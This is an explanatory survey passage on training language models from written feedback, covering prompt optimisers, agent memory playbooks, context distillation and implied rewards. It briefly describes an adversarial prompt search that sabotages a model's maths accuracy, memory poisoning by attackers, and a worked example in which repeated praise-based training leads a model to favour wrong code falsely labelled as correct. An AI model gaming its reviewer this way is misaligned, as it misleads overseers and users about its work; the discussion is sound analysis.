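Although GRPO did better on AIME, instructions can also improve a model's mathematics. GEPA raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 49.3 to 59.3 on the same competition. Unlike a weight update, instructions can also be used with a different model. The prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

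### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. A model reads the best version of a text so far, along with all the earlier feedback, and writes a new version. An evaluator compares the two, picks the better one and explains the choice. The loop adds this explanation to the feedback even when the new version loses.

Their main test was drug design. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model can edit it like any other text. The aim is to find a molecule that binds strongly to a given protein and also resembles a usable drug. The score is

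$$s = -\text{Vina} - 10\,(1 - \text{QED})$$

where Vina is a docking program's estimate of the binding energy, with more negative values for stronger binding, and QED measures resemblance to known drugs on a scale from 0 to 1. Stanford AI Lab gives an example. One molecule has a Vina of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so its score is 6.8 − 1.76 = 5.04. Another, the heart drug metoprolol, has −7.1 and 0.714, so its score is 7.1 − 2.86 = 4.24.

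According to the written feedback, the first molecule binds less strongly, despite its higher total, because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps metoprolol bind to the protein. A reader couldn't learn this from the two scores. A chemist who read the feedback might keep the first molecule's structure and add an amine, which is the kind of edit the language model is asked to make in Feedback Descent.

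Across six proteins, the best molecules Feedback Descent found had an average score of 9.91. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules, averaged 8.90, and the best in a database of 260,155 molecules averaged 9.89. According to Stanford AI Lab, Feedback Descent also needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT on average, and each call runs a simulation.

The figure of 3.8 doesn't measure the value of words alone. REINVENT learned from the score, whereas Feedback Descent's language model already knew some chemistry and also received facts about the protein and comparisons with known compounds. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the feedback by running their own system with less of it:

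| Feedback to the language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full explanation | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None, with many independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Explanations attached to the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only which molecule was better helped very little, and misplaced explanations were worse than none. Nearly half of the 1.74-point gap between the first two rows comes from one protein, so the typical benefit is smaller than the average suggests. Lee and colleagues also misplaced only some of the explanations and concluded that performance declines gradually as more are misplaced. But on two of the three proteins they tested, the score was higher with half misplaced than with a quarter, so the results are too noisy to show a steady decline.

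Access to earlier feedback also mattered. TextGrad revises a molecule using only the latest critique, and after 1,000 steps it averaged 7.89, less than independent attempts with no feedback. The original TextGrad study ran similar tasks for only about ten steps.

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why feedback helps. If a critique points in the right direction on average, each edit can remove a fixed fraction of the remaining error, however many features of the text there are to change. Without directions, someone might try N random versions and keep the best. The expected error then shrinks roughly in proportion to

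$$N^{-2/d}$$

where d is the number of independent features. Halving the error takes 2^(d/2) times as many attempts, which is twice as many for two features and 1,024 times as many for 20. The proof assumes a smooth score and critiques that are right on average, and Lee and colleagues call it motivation, not a guarantee. It also compares critiques with random sampling and an exhaustive search, neither of which uses earlier scores to decide where to look next. GRPO does use them, so the exponential penalty doesn't automatically apply to it.

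The same loop also worked on prompts. Lee and colleagues tested Feedback Descent on four of GEPA's tasks, where it averaged 62.4 with Qwen3-8B, compared with GEPA's 61.3, and 66.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with GEPA's 67.0. GEPA's varied pool of prompts and Feedback Descent's full history of critiques therefore seem to be about equally good ways to avoid getting stuck.

### Keeping a memory while working

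GEPA and Feedback Descent search for a good text and then stop. An agent that works for months needs a memory that grows, and a person or a system has to decide what to add to it.

Having a model rewrite the whole memory after each task can make an agent less accurate. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier memory system of this kind on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, file storage and other apps. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model summarised the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

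Their own system, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite everything. It stores each lesson as a separate entry with an identification number and two counters, one for how often the entry helped and one for how often it did harm. A lesson passes through several steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. A second copy of the model, the reflector, reads the attempt and any feedback and works out what to learn from it.
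3. A third copy, the curator, turns this into a few short entries or changes to existing ones.
4. Ordinary software adds the entries to the playbook and updates the counters. It also compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates, either after every change or when the playbook becomes too long for the prompt.

The model in the main experiments was DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld column gives the average of four success rates, and the other two columns give accuracy on financial tasks, labelling figures in company reports (FiNER) and calculating with financial formulas (Formula):

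| Playbook | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Built in advance, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Built in advance, without correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Updated during the test, without correct answers | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Lessons stored in memory are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. On AppWorld, ACE did almost as well without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. Labelling financial terms provides no such signal. On that task, without the answers, a playbook built before the test added almost nothing, and one updated during the test made the agent worse.

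A simplified version of ACE, with no reflector and only one pass through the training tasks, scored 55.1 on AppWorld, achieving three-quarters of the full system's improvement. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping lessons as separate entries.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Agrawal and colleagues about how long stored text should be. Agrawal and colleagues see it as a strength that GEPA's prompts are up to nine times shorter than those of an earlier optimiser that includes worked examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that short prompts leave out details an agent needs, such as how a particular tool behaves. On AppWorld, GEPA's prompts scored 46.4 and ACE's playbook 59.4. But Zhang and colleagues concede that HotpotQA, one of GEPA's best tasks, often needs only a brief general instruction. The right length seems to depend on whether the task has many local details or one underlying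 method.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from past tasks, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar past tasks and puts only their lessons in the agent's prompt. Afterwards, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and extracts new lessons, including warnings from failures. The system adds these to the memory and never merges or deletes anything. Ouyang and colleagues chose this simple approach so that they could measure the value of the lessons themselves.

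On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The agents also took about one fewer step per task. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.0% to 57.4%. A system that stored records of past attempts instead of lessons reached 53.4%.

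Adding lessons from failures to an agent's memory improved its results. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. A rival system that stores successful routines fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues added failures to it. An agent can learn from a failure if it has an explanation of what went wrong, but a record of the failure alone may only give it a bad example to follow.

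The judge that decided which attempts had succeeded was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar results for accuracies between 70% and 90%. This is plausible because a sensible lesson such as "check that the filter is on" is useful whether the attempt was labeled a success or a failure.

There is less evidence that lessons transfer between websites. Only 29 of the WebArena tasks involve several sites. On those tasks, ReasoningBank added one success for Gemini 2.5 Flash, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

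A memory can also use GRPO's idea of comparing several attempts at the same task. In Training-Free GRPO, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model reads a group of attempts and describes what the better ones did differently. The method adds this description to a library of lessons that later prompts include, instead of calculating advantages and updating the weights as GRPO does. ReasoningBank can also compare attempts before writing its lessons. When it compared five attempts at each shopping task, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%.

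### Where stored text fails

Two papers from 2026 report that playbooks are hard to maintain. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that the published version of ACE only added entries and did not prune them effectively, although the design calls for removing duplicates. The playbook grew so quickly that the researchers capped it at 100 entries. *DeepEdu-F*, which builds an agent for education in Vietnam, notes that ACE's basic equation does not specify how to write the edits or which entries to show the model once the playbook is large. Both decisions went wrong in practice, and the researchers added a component to handle them.

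A long playbook takes up space in the prompt and costs money to process. Providers can reduce this cost by saving and reusing the calculations for text that appears at the start of every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that this applied to 91.8% of ACE's input tokens with GPT-5.1, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%. The model still has to find the relevant entry among hundreds, though.

If the system shows the agent only some of the entries, it has to identify the relevant ones before the agent has started work. A search by similarity would probably find the note "when removing duplicates, keep the original order" if a user asked for a function that removes duplicates. It might miss the note if the user asked for a list of everyone who had visited a shop, in order of their first visit, even though the same advice applies. A lesson stored in the weights doesn't need a search, but the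 model may still fail to apply it to the second request.

Lessons also go out of date. Tayal and colleagues warn that old knowledge can mislead an agent when its environment changes, and that an error in memory can spread to later tasks. Suppose an agent notes that a shop's returns page is under "Account", and the shop then moves it to "Orders". ReasoningBank would keep the old note alongside any new one. ACE's counters could show that the old note had started to do harm, but only if the agent traces its failure to the note. Tayal and colleagues add that attackers can plant false memories.

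A lesson in the prompt works only if the model can follow it. "Check each step of the algebra" doesn't help a model that can't tell a valid step from an invalid one. Even irrelevant text in a prompt can have large effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini do worse without changing the task. A few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, placed around the instruction on how to format the answer, reduced the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model had copied the placeholder for the answer instead of replacing it with a number.

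Memory is sometimes an adequate substitute for training. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, storing a user's preferences worked as quickly as training a separate model for that user. Preferences suit a text file because they are easy to state and follow.

### Moving an instruction into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaves with it. Let c be the text to absorb, such as a rule or a playbook. The teacher is the original model with c in its prompt, and the student is a copy that sees only the user's request, x. The loss is

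$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the student's weights, and y for a response that the teacher wrote. At each position in the response, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose c is "Use British spelling", and the next word must be "colour" or "color". With the instruction, the model gives "colour" a probability of 0.9. Without it, the probability is 0.2. The loss at this position is

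$$0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

A language model calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each word. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.7 for "colour" and +0.7 for "color". A step of size 1 in the opposite direction raises the score for "colour" by 0.7 and lowers the score for "color" by 0.7. The odds of "colour" rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^1.4, or about 1.01, so its probability rises to 0.50 and the loss falls to 0.36. Real training changes the weights, which affect many words at once, so the steps are less exact. After enough steps, the student writes "colour" nine times in ten with no instruction in its prompt.

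The student will also write "color" one time in ten, because the teacher does. Context distillation copies how the model behaves when given the instruction, including its failures to follow it. If the original model can't follow a rule, distilling the rule won't teach it to.

Developers don't have to compare all the probabilities. They can collect the teacher's responses, remove c from the prompts and fine-tune the student on the result. The average loss is then

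$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{teacher}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student}) + H(\text{teacher})$$

where H, the entropy of the teacher's responses, doesn't depend on the student. Fine-tuning on the responses therefore has the same aim as matching the probabilities. It is simpler but noisier, since each response shows only one of the words the teacher might have chosen.

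OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in 2024, begins with a supervised stage of this kind. A model receives a request and the relevant parts of OpenAI's written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Another model discards poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns to recall the relevant rules and to give answers that comply with them. A reinforcement learning stage follows, so the effect of the text alone can't be determined from the finished model.

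The critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI works similarly, since the model has the written principles in its prompt only while it revises its responses. In both methods, the model learns from examples of the principles in use, so its behaviour depends on the situations they cover as well as the wording of the principles.

On-policy context distillation (2026) has the student, rather than the teacher, write the responses, so that, as in other on-policy distillation, the student practises recovering from its own mistakes. Without the instruction to use British spelling, the student may begin an essay with American spelling, which the teacher's own essays would rarely do. The teacher's probabilities may then be less helpful than usual, because once "color" has appeared twice in the essay, the teacher may also favour American spelling despite the instruction.

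SDPO, described earlier, is a special case in which the text the student absorbs is feedback on the answer it has just written. Distilling a standing instruction or a playbook uses the same calculation, but with text that applies to many requests. Distillation is therefore a natural way to shorten a memory that has grown too long for the prompt.

Distillation needs a new round of training for each new text. Sakana AI's Text-to-LoRA (2025) avoids this by training a separate network that reads a description of a task and produces the weight changes directly. To keep the output small, it uses a standard technique called LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two narrow ones:

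$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The network learns from example tasks to produce A and B, either by imitating changes found by ordinary training or by improving the adapted model's results. Once trained, it can produce A and B from a new description in one pass.

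Text-to-LoRA's network works from descriptions of what a task involves, such as solving school mathematics problems. Its success with these descriptions doesn't establish that a network could turn critiques into useful weight changes, because a critique identifies what was wrong with one answer. The network was also trained in the ordinary way, with a numerical loss.

### When a memory becomes training

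The same note can therefore affect a model in several ways. Suppose the note is again "when removing duplicates, keep the original order", and that it leads an agent to write a correct function. What remains after someone deletes the note depends on what happened to the function:

| Use of the function | Effect on the weights | After someone deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives it to the user | None | The benefit disappears |
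| Developers train on it with the note in the prompt | The model gets better at using the note | Some of the benefit may remain |
| Developers train on it without the note in the prompt | The model learns to keep the order unprompted | The benefit can remain |

Memory influences a model's behaviour while it is in the prompt. It influences the weights when it shapes the responses or probabilities that the model is trained to reproduce. MulFeRL belongs in the middle row because it keeps its comments in the prompt during the update, and context distillation belongs in the last row.

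A company can perform a rough form of context distillation without intending to. It might train its next model on its agent's successful sessions but leave out a playbook that was in the agent's prompt. The new model may then pick up the playbook's mistakes along with its useful lessons.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a readable playbook makes it easy to remove information for legal or privacy reasons, because someone can find the entry and delete it. That works as long as the model's weights stay fixed. Once a model has trained on responses that the entry influenced, deleting the entry no longer removes its effect. The developer would also have to find those responses and retrain the model without them.

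## Whether the number disappears or is only hidden

Luo and colleagues present the feedback-conditional policy (FCP) as a way to train without scalar rewards, and the other methods that use language feedback directly could be described similarly. A sceptic can object that the mathematics of a method may imply a reward that nobody wrote down, and that researchers may use scores to prepare the data or to choose between results.

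### The reward behind a request for praise

Luo and colleagues supply the mathematics for the first objection themselves. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}[r(o)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Let c⁺ be a comment of praise, let the reward r(o) be log p(c⁺ | x, o), the log-probability that the reviewer gives response o this praise, and set β to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

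$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,p(c^+ \mid x, o)}{\pi(o)} = \log P(c^+ \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, c^+)\big)$$

The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule, because the numerator equals the total probability of praise, P(c⁺ | x), times the posterior that FCP trains the model to approximate. P(c⁺ | x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals the posterior, so the posterior is the best policy. Conditioning on praise therefore has the same solution as maximising the log-probability of praise under a KL penalty.

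The two-function example shows the trade-off. The reference model writes the function that loses the order with probability 0.9 and the one that keeps it with probability 0.1. The reviewer praises the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so their rewards are log 0.2 and log 0.8, or about −1.609 and −0.223.

| Policy | Probability of keeping the order | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Reward minus KL |
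|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | −1.471 | 0 | −1.471 |
| Posterior after praise | 0.31 | −1.183 | 0.164 | −1.347 |
| Always keeps the order | 1.00 | −0.223 | 2.303 | −2.526 |

Always writing the better function earns the highest reward, but the penalty for moving so far from the reference model outweighs it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already described the general case. For any reward r, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. When r is the log-probability of praise and β is 1, the multiplier is the probability of praise.

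### What repeated rounds favour

FCP's online stage applies the same multiplier again. After the offline stage, the model in the example keeps the order with probability 4/13, or about 0.31. Suppose it now writes 1,300 responses with praise in its prompt. About 400 of them keep the order and 900 lose it. The reviewer praises 320 of the 400 and 180 of the 900. Of these 500 praised responses, 320 keep the order, so a model that fits the data exactly will keep the order with probability 0.64 when its prompt contains praise.

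After n such steps, counting the offline stage as the first, the probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\;p(c^+ \mid x, o)^n$$

This is the solution to the original reward problem with β = 1/n. Each round therefore weakens the penalty that keeps the policy near the original model, and after many rounds the penalty is almost gone. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

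The model ends up most often writing the response the reviewer is most likely to praise, which may not be the best one. Suppose the reference model writes a third function once in a hundred attempts. This function loses the order but includes a comment confidently claiming to keep it, and the reviewer praises it with probability 0.9. At first it is rare, and the correct function gains on the ordinary wrong one as before. But each step multiplies the third function's odds relative to the correct one by 0.9/0.8. It overtakes the correct function at the 20th step, and by the 40th the model writes it 92% of the time. Real training never fits the posterior exactly, so the step counts are only illustrative.

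A perfect reviewer avoids this problem. If the reviewer always gives the praise to correct responses and never to wrong ones, the first step removes all the wrong responses. The multiplier for every correct response is 1, so further rounds don't change their relative probabilities.

A single online update also resembles reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on its own responses amounts to a policy gradient in which every response has an advantage of 1. An advantage that is the same for good and bad responses contains no judgement. The judgement comes from the comment that the software puts before each response. If the model writes a response after a request for praise and the reviewer repeats that praise, training makes the response more likely after praise. If the reviewer criticises it, training makes it more likely after the criticism instead. The first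 update of each round therefore changes the model's behaviour after praise, on average, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c^+)}\big[\,p(c^+ \mid x, o)\,\nabla \log \pi(o \mid x, c^+)\,\big]$$

which is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 when the reviewer repeats the praise and 0 otherwise. Real reviewers rarely repeat a comment word for word, so in practice the effect depends on the model treating similar praise alike.

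### The reward behind a self-teacher

Self-distillation also implies a reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the fact that the reverse KL divergence has two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}[\log \text{teacher}] + H(\text{student})$$

The student therefore maximises a reward for each token, equal to the log of the teacher's probability for that token, plus a bonus H for keeping its own probabilities spread out.

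*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) derives a reward for the whole response. If the teacher were the best policy in Korbak and colleagues' formula, rearranging the formula would give a reward of β × log(teacher/student) plus a constant. With β = 1, the log term is the sum of SDPO's token advantages over the response. The derivation relies on the paper's "in-context assumption" that a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves roughly like the best next policy.

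Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested a consequence of this assumption. They prove that with an ideal teacher and a right-or-wrong reward, three updates point in the same direction: the policy gradient, fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, and distillation towards the teacher. They then split the LiveCodeBench programming problems in half and computed SDPO's update on one half. They compared it with the direction that would raise the reward on the other half, which they estimated with GRPO. The table gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

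| Model | GRPO's update | SDPO's update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 ± 0.01 | −0.17 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.11 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.42 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

The errors for Qwen3-14B are too large to separate the methods. The measurement covers only the start of training, and it may favour GRPO because it uses a GRPO update as the standard. But the accuracy of the trained models also favours GRPO. After 200 steps, GRPO had raised accuracy on the unseen problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points for the three models, while SDPO had lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

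The mismatch fits the bias that Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge in SDPO's advantages. Random variation in SDPO's updates does not explain it, because the updates were nearly identical across random seeds. SDPO may well have a hidden reward, but in these experiments that reward was a poor substitute for passing the tests on new problems.

Some researchers have responded by restoring an explicit reward. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) gives a positive weight to the teacher's choices that raise the student's expected reward and a negative weight to those that lower it. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward term to the KL loss, so the best policy becomes a version of the teacher that favours higher-reward responses, rather than the teacher itself.

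### Why an implied reward proves little

Nearly any change in a model's probabilities maximises some reward, so the fact that FCP and SDPO each maximise one does not show that they are ordinary reinforcement learning under another name. For any target policy that uses only responses the starting model can already write, that target is the optimum when the reward is log(target/start) and the KL penalty towards the starting model has weight β = 1.

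*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives an extreme case, where the reward for a response is the model's own log-probability of writing it. The best policy then raises the model's probabilities to a power and rescales them. With β = 1, the power is 2, so the 0.9 and 0.1 of the two-function example become 0.81 and 0.01, or about 0.99 and 0.01 after rescaling. The wrong function is now more probable even though no one has judged either function, and the result is still the exact solution to a reward problem. The important distinctions are therefore where the reward comes from and whether training has to compute it.

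Korbak and colleagues reverse the sceptic's argument. They argue that maximising a reward without a KL penalty makes a model degenerate, while moving a model towards a good target distribution works well without any reinforcement learning. They conclude that describing KL-penalised training as reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". They also argue that this redescription does not cover methods that minimise the forward KL, because those methods average over responses from the target, not the policy.

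FCP minimises the forward KL because nobody can compute the implied reward for a human reviewer. Both orders of the KL divergence have the same solution if the model can match the posterior exactly. A model that only approximates the posterior may learn a different policy under each order, so the reward problem describes FCP's target better than it describes how FCP trains. The online stage is closer to reinforcement learning, as the update above shows, though it also trains the model on every comment that isn't praise.

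A similar defence applies to self-distillation. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) notes that its token values look like advantages but come entirely from the student's and teacher's probabilities.

### Where explicit scores enter

The sceptic's other objection is harder to answer because it concerns actual scores. Luo and colleagues say that FCP matches its rivals "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". That is true of the algorithm as they define it, but in their mathematics experiment they checked which responses were correct, dropped the problems with only right or only wrong answers, and paired one correct response with one incorrect one for each remaining problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores from 0 to 10 to choose comments for the pool of praise.

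The pairing could matter a great deal. In the two-function example, only one response in ten keeps the order, and a model trained on the reviewer's comments keeps it after praise with probability 0.31. If the researchers balance the data so that half the responses keep the order, training on the same reviewer's comments raises that probability to 0.80. Balancing multiplies the odds of the better function by 9, while the comments multiply them by 4. The real effect must have been much smaller, since the whole offline stage raised average accuracy by less than two points. Luo and colleagues did not report a run without the pairing, so its contribution is unknown.

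In SDPO, the verifier's verdicts determine which attempts appear in the teacher's prompt as correct solutions. If the attempt under review passed, it serves as its own solution, which probably makes its tokens more likely, much as a positive reward would. In the science and tool-use tests, where the environment returned no written feedback, SDPO's only outside information was which attempts had succeeded.

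Text optimisers use scores to decide which texts to keep. In Feedback Descent, the editing model reads the evaluator's explanations, but a separate verdict determines which text counts as the best so far. Lee and colleagues write this verdict as 1 if the new text is better and 0 if it isn't. Stanford AI Lab describes the same kind of selection in GEPA and in two other systems that evolve texts, EvoPrompt and AlphaEvolve.

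Other methods fall between scoring the whole response and using no score. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of a critique to the part of the response it describes and turns the match into a training signal for that part. The word "redundant" could then count against only the repeated sentences.

| Method | What gets a score | Who or what scores it | Where the score enters |
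|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each response | A verifier or reward model | The update |
| Text2Grad | Each part of a response that the critique mentions | The method, from the critique | The update |
| FCP, choosing responses | Each response, as right or wrong | A check of the answer | Before offline training |
| FCP, choosing praise | Each response, from 0 to 10 | GPT-5-nano | When building the pool of praise |
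| SDPO | Each attempt, as a success or failure | A verifier | When building the teacher's prompt |
| Training on logged user replies (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Nothing | Nobody | Nowhere |
| GEPA | Each prompt's results | The task's evaluator | When choosing which prompts to keep and revise |
| Feedback Descent | Each new text against the current best | An evaluator, such as a docking program | When choosing which text to keep |
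| ReasoningBank | Each attempt, as a success or failure | A model | When extracting lessons |

The row with no scores shows that a method can work without them, although the improvements in that experiment were slight. The methods in the other rows depend on scores, which limits where researchers can repeat the published results. If a developer uses written feedback because no program can check the answers, a person or a model must judge them before the developer can pair right responses with wrong ones or identify the successful attempt for SDPO's teacher.

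### A score that selects and a score that replaces

Using a number to choose training examples is different from using it in place of a critique. Suppose two responses both score 8, but the comment on one is "redundant but correct" and the comment on the other is "compact but full of typos". GRPO would train the model using only the 8. FCP would train it on each response with its own comment, so the model could still learn to associate the first comment with repetition and the second with spelling mistakes. The score would affect only whether the software later used those comments as requests.

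*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) stresses that SDPO's advantage changes at every token, so its numbers also preserve distinctions that a single score would lose. Stanford AI Lab objects that even a score at every step doesn't show the learner what went wrong or how to fix it. The objection applies to methods that score only what the model wrote. SDPO also assigns values to tokens the model could have written instead, such as the closing bracket that should have replaced the stray "+ 1". Its update therefore includes the correction but not the reason for it.

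### Which of the three claims survive

The claim that learning needs numbers holds for FCP, SDPO and every other method that changes weights, because they compute a loss and follow its gradient. Text optimisation has no loss or gradient of its own. It depends on numbers only because the language model computes probabilities to write text, and because most text optimisation systems score or compare the results.

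The claim that each judgement must reach the learner as a single number holds for GRPO and for the policies that Ye and Benton trained on a proxy judge's scores. It fails for FCP, where the whole comment stays in the prompt, and for SDPO, where the feedback produces many values for each response. In Feedback Descent and GEPA, the claim fails for the model that revises the text, because that model reads the full explanation, but both methods use a score or a comparison to decide which version to keep.

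None of these methods strengthens or weakens Sutton's hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising a scalar reward. Luo and colleagues suggest that FCP reopens the debate because earlier critics had counterexamples but no alternative to scalar reward. Their own derivation weakens this suggestion, since it identifies a scalar reward that FCP's ideal policy maximises under a KL penalty. But the derivation doesn't support Sutton either, because the penalty depends on how often the policy writes a response and so isn't a fixed reward for that response. Without the penalty, the best policy in the two-function example would keep the order every time, not 31% of the time. The implied reward also measures how likely a reviewer is to praise a function, whereas the user wanted a function that works.

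## How much of a critique reaches the model

People who favour training on language feedback usually argue that it contains more information than a score. Information can be measured in bits, so part of this argument can be checked with arithmetic. The rest depends on how much of the information in a critique affects the model's behaviour on its next task.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a test with probability p, finding out whether one attempt passed gives, on average,

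$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. At that rate a pass is worth 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts, and a failure is worth almost nothing because everyone expected it.

Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.4, so it solves the problem about 1% of the time. A reviewer who reports only which step went wrong first gives 1.6 bits of information on average, about twenty times as much as a pass/fail verdict on the whole solution. If that step had nine equally plausible replacements, naming the right one would add 3.2 bits.

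A long comment doesn't necessarily contain much information of this kind, since many of its words could change without changing the advice. Errors in the comment reduce the information further. If a 64-line program has one faulty line, and it is equally likely to be any of them, a correct line number gives 6 bits. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time and otherwise names a random wrong line gives 3.3 bits. That is still far more than 0.08 bits, provided the model doesn't treat every comment as certain.

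Information also depends on what the reader already knows. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured this by asking a large and a small model to improve flawed responses, with and without feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the problem:

| Flawed responses | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with flaws the researchers introduced | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
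| 2,000 with flaws the researchers introduced | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| 1,000 from naturalistic data | Large | 70% | 89% |
| 1,000 from naturalistic data | Small | 26% | 53% |

The large model could find most of the introduced flaws by itself, so the feedback added little. The small model gained more but still failed to fix nearly half of the naturalistic problems when told what was wrong. These figures are for revisions made with the feedback in the prompt, so they don't measure how much of the feedback a model internalises.

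### What STRIDE's argument proves

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, present the information argument formally. Let R be the reward and Z the guidance that would put the model's reasoning right. Then

$$I(R;Z) \le H(R)$$

where I(R; Z) is the number of bits that the reward gives about the guidance. For a pass-or-fail reward, H(R) is at most 1.

STRIDE calls this a rate-distortion analysis. Rate-distortion theory works out how many bits are needed to keep errors below a chosen level, which requires a measure of how bad each error is. STRIDE doesn't define one, so its argument amounts to the inequality above. The inequality is correct, but it limits the information in only one reward at a time, and a training run collects millions of them. It also sets no lower limit on the useful information in a critique, which could contain hundreds of bits and still be useless.

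When scores aren't limited to pass or fail, a judge could in principle give every text its own score, because texts can be listed in order. It therefore doesn't follow, as Zhang and colleagues argue, that different mistakes must end up with the same score because reasoning has many dimensions and a score has one. But GRPO couldn't make use of such a numbering, because it uses the score to set how strongly to reinforce or discourage a response. Information is therefore lost partly because of how the algorithm uses the score.

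Their illustration, designed to show the advantage of words, uses the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One solution continues with 2x = 13 + 5 and another jumps straight to x = 3, and both get a score of 0.2. The written feedback distinguishes them by criticising the handling of the 5 in the first and the missing steps in the second. But it leaves out the most important fact, which is that x = 3 is wrong and the correct answer is 4.

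STRIDE's training method is more convincing than its proof. It trains a generator, which solves problems, alongside a verifier, which comments on each step:

1. The generator trains with ordinary GRPO on whether its final answers are correct.
2. The verifier comments on the generator's solutions and earns a reward of 1 when its overall verdict is right.
3. When every attempt at a problem fails and the verifier recognises the failure, the software finds the first step that the verifier marked as wrong. The generator then restarts from that step and from each earlier one, with the verifier's comments in its prompt.
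4. GRPO trains the generator on these new attempts, again using only the final answers.

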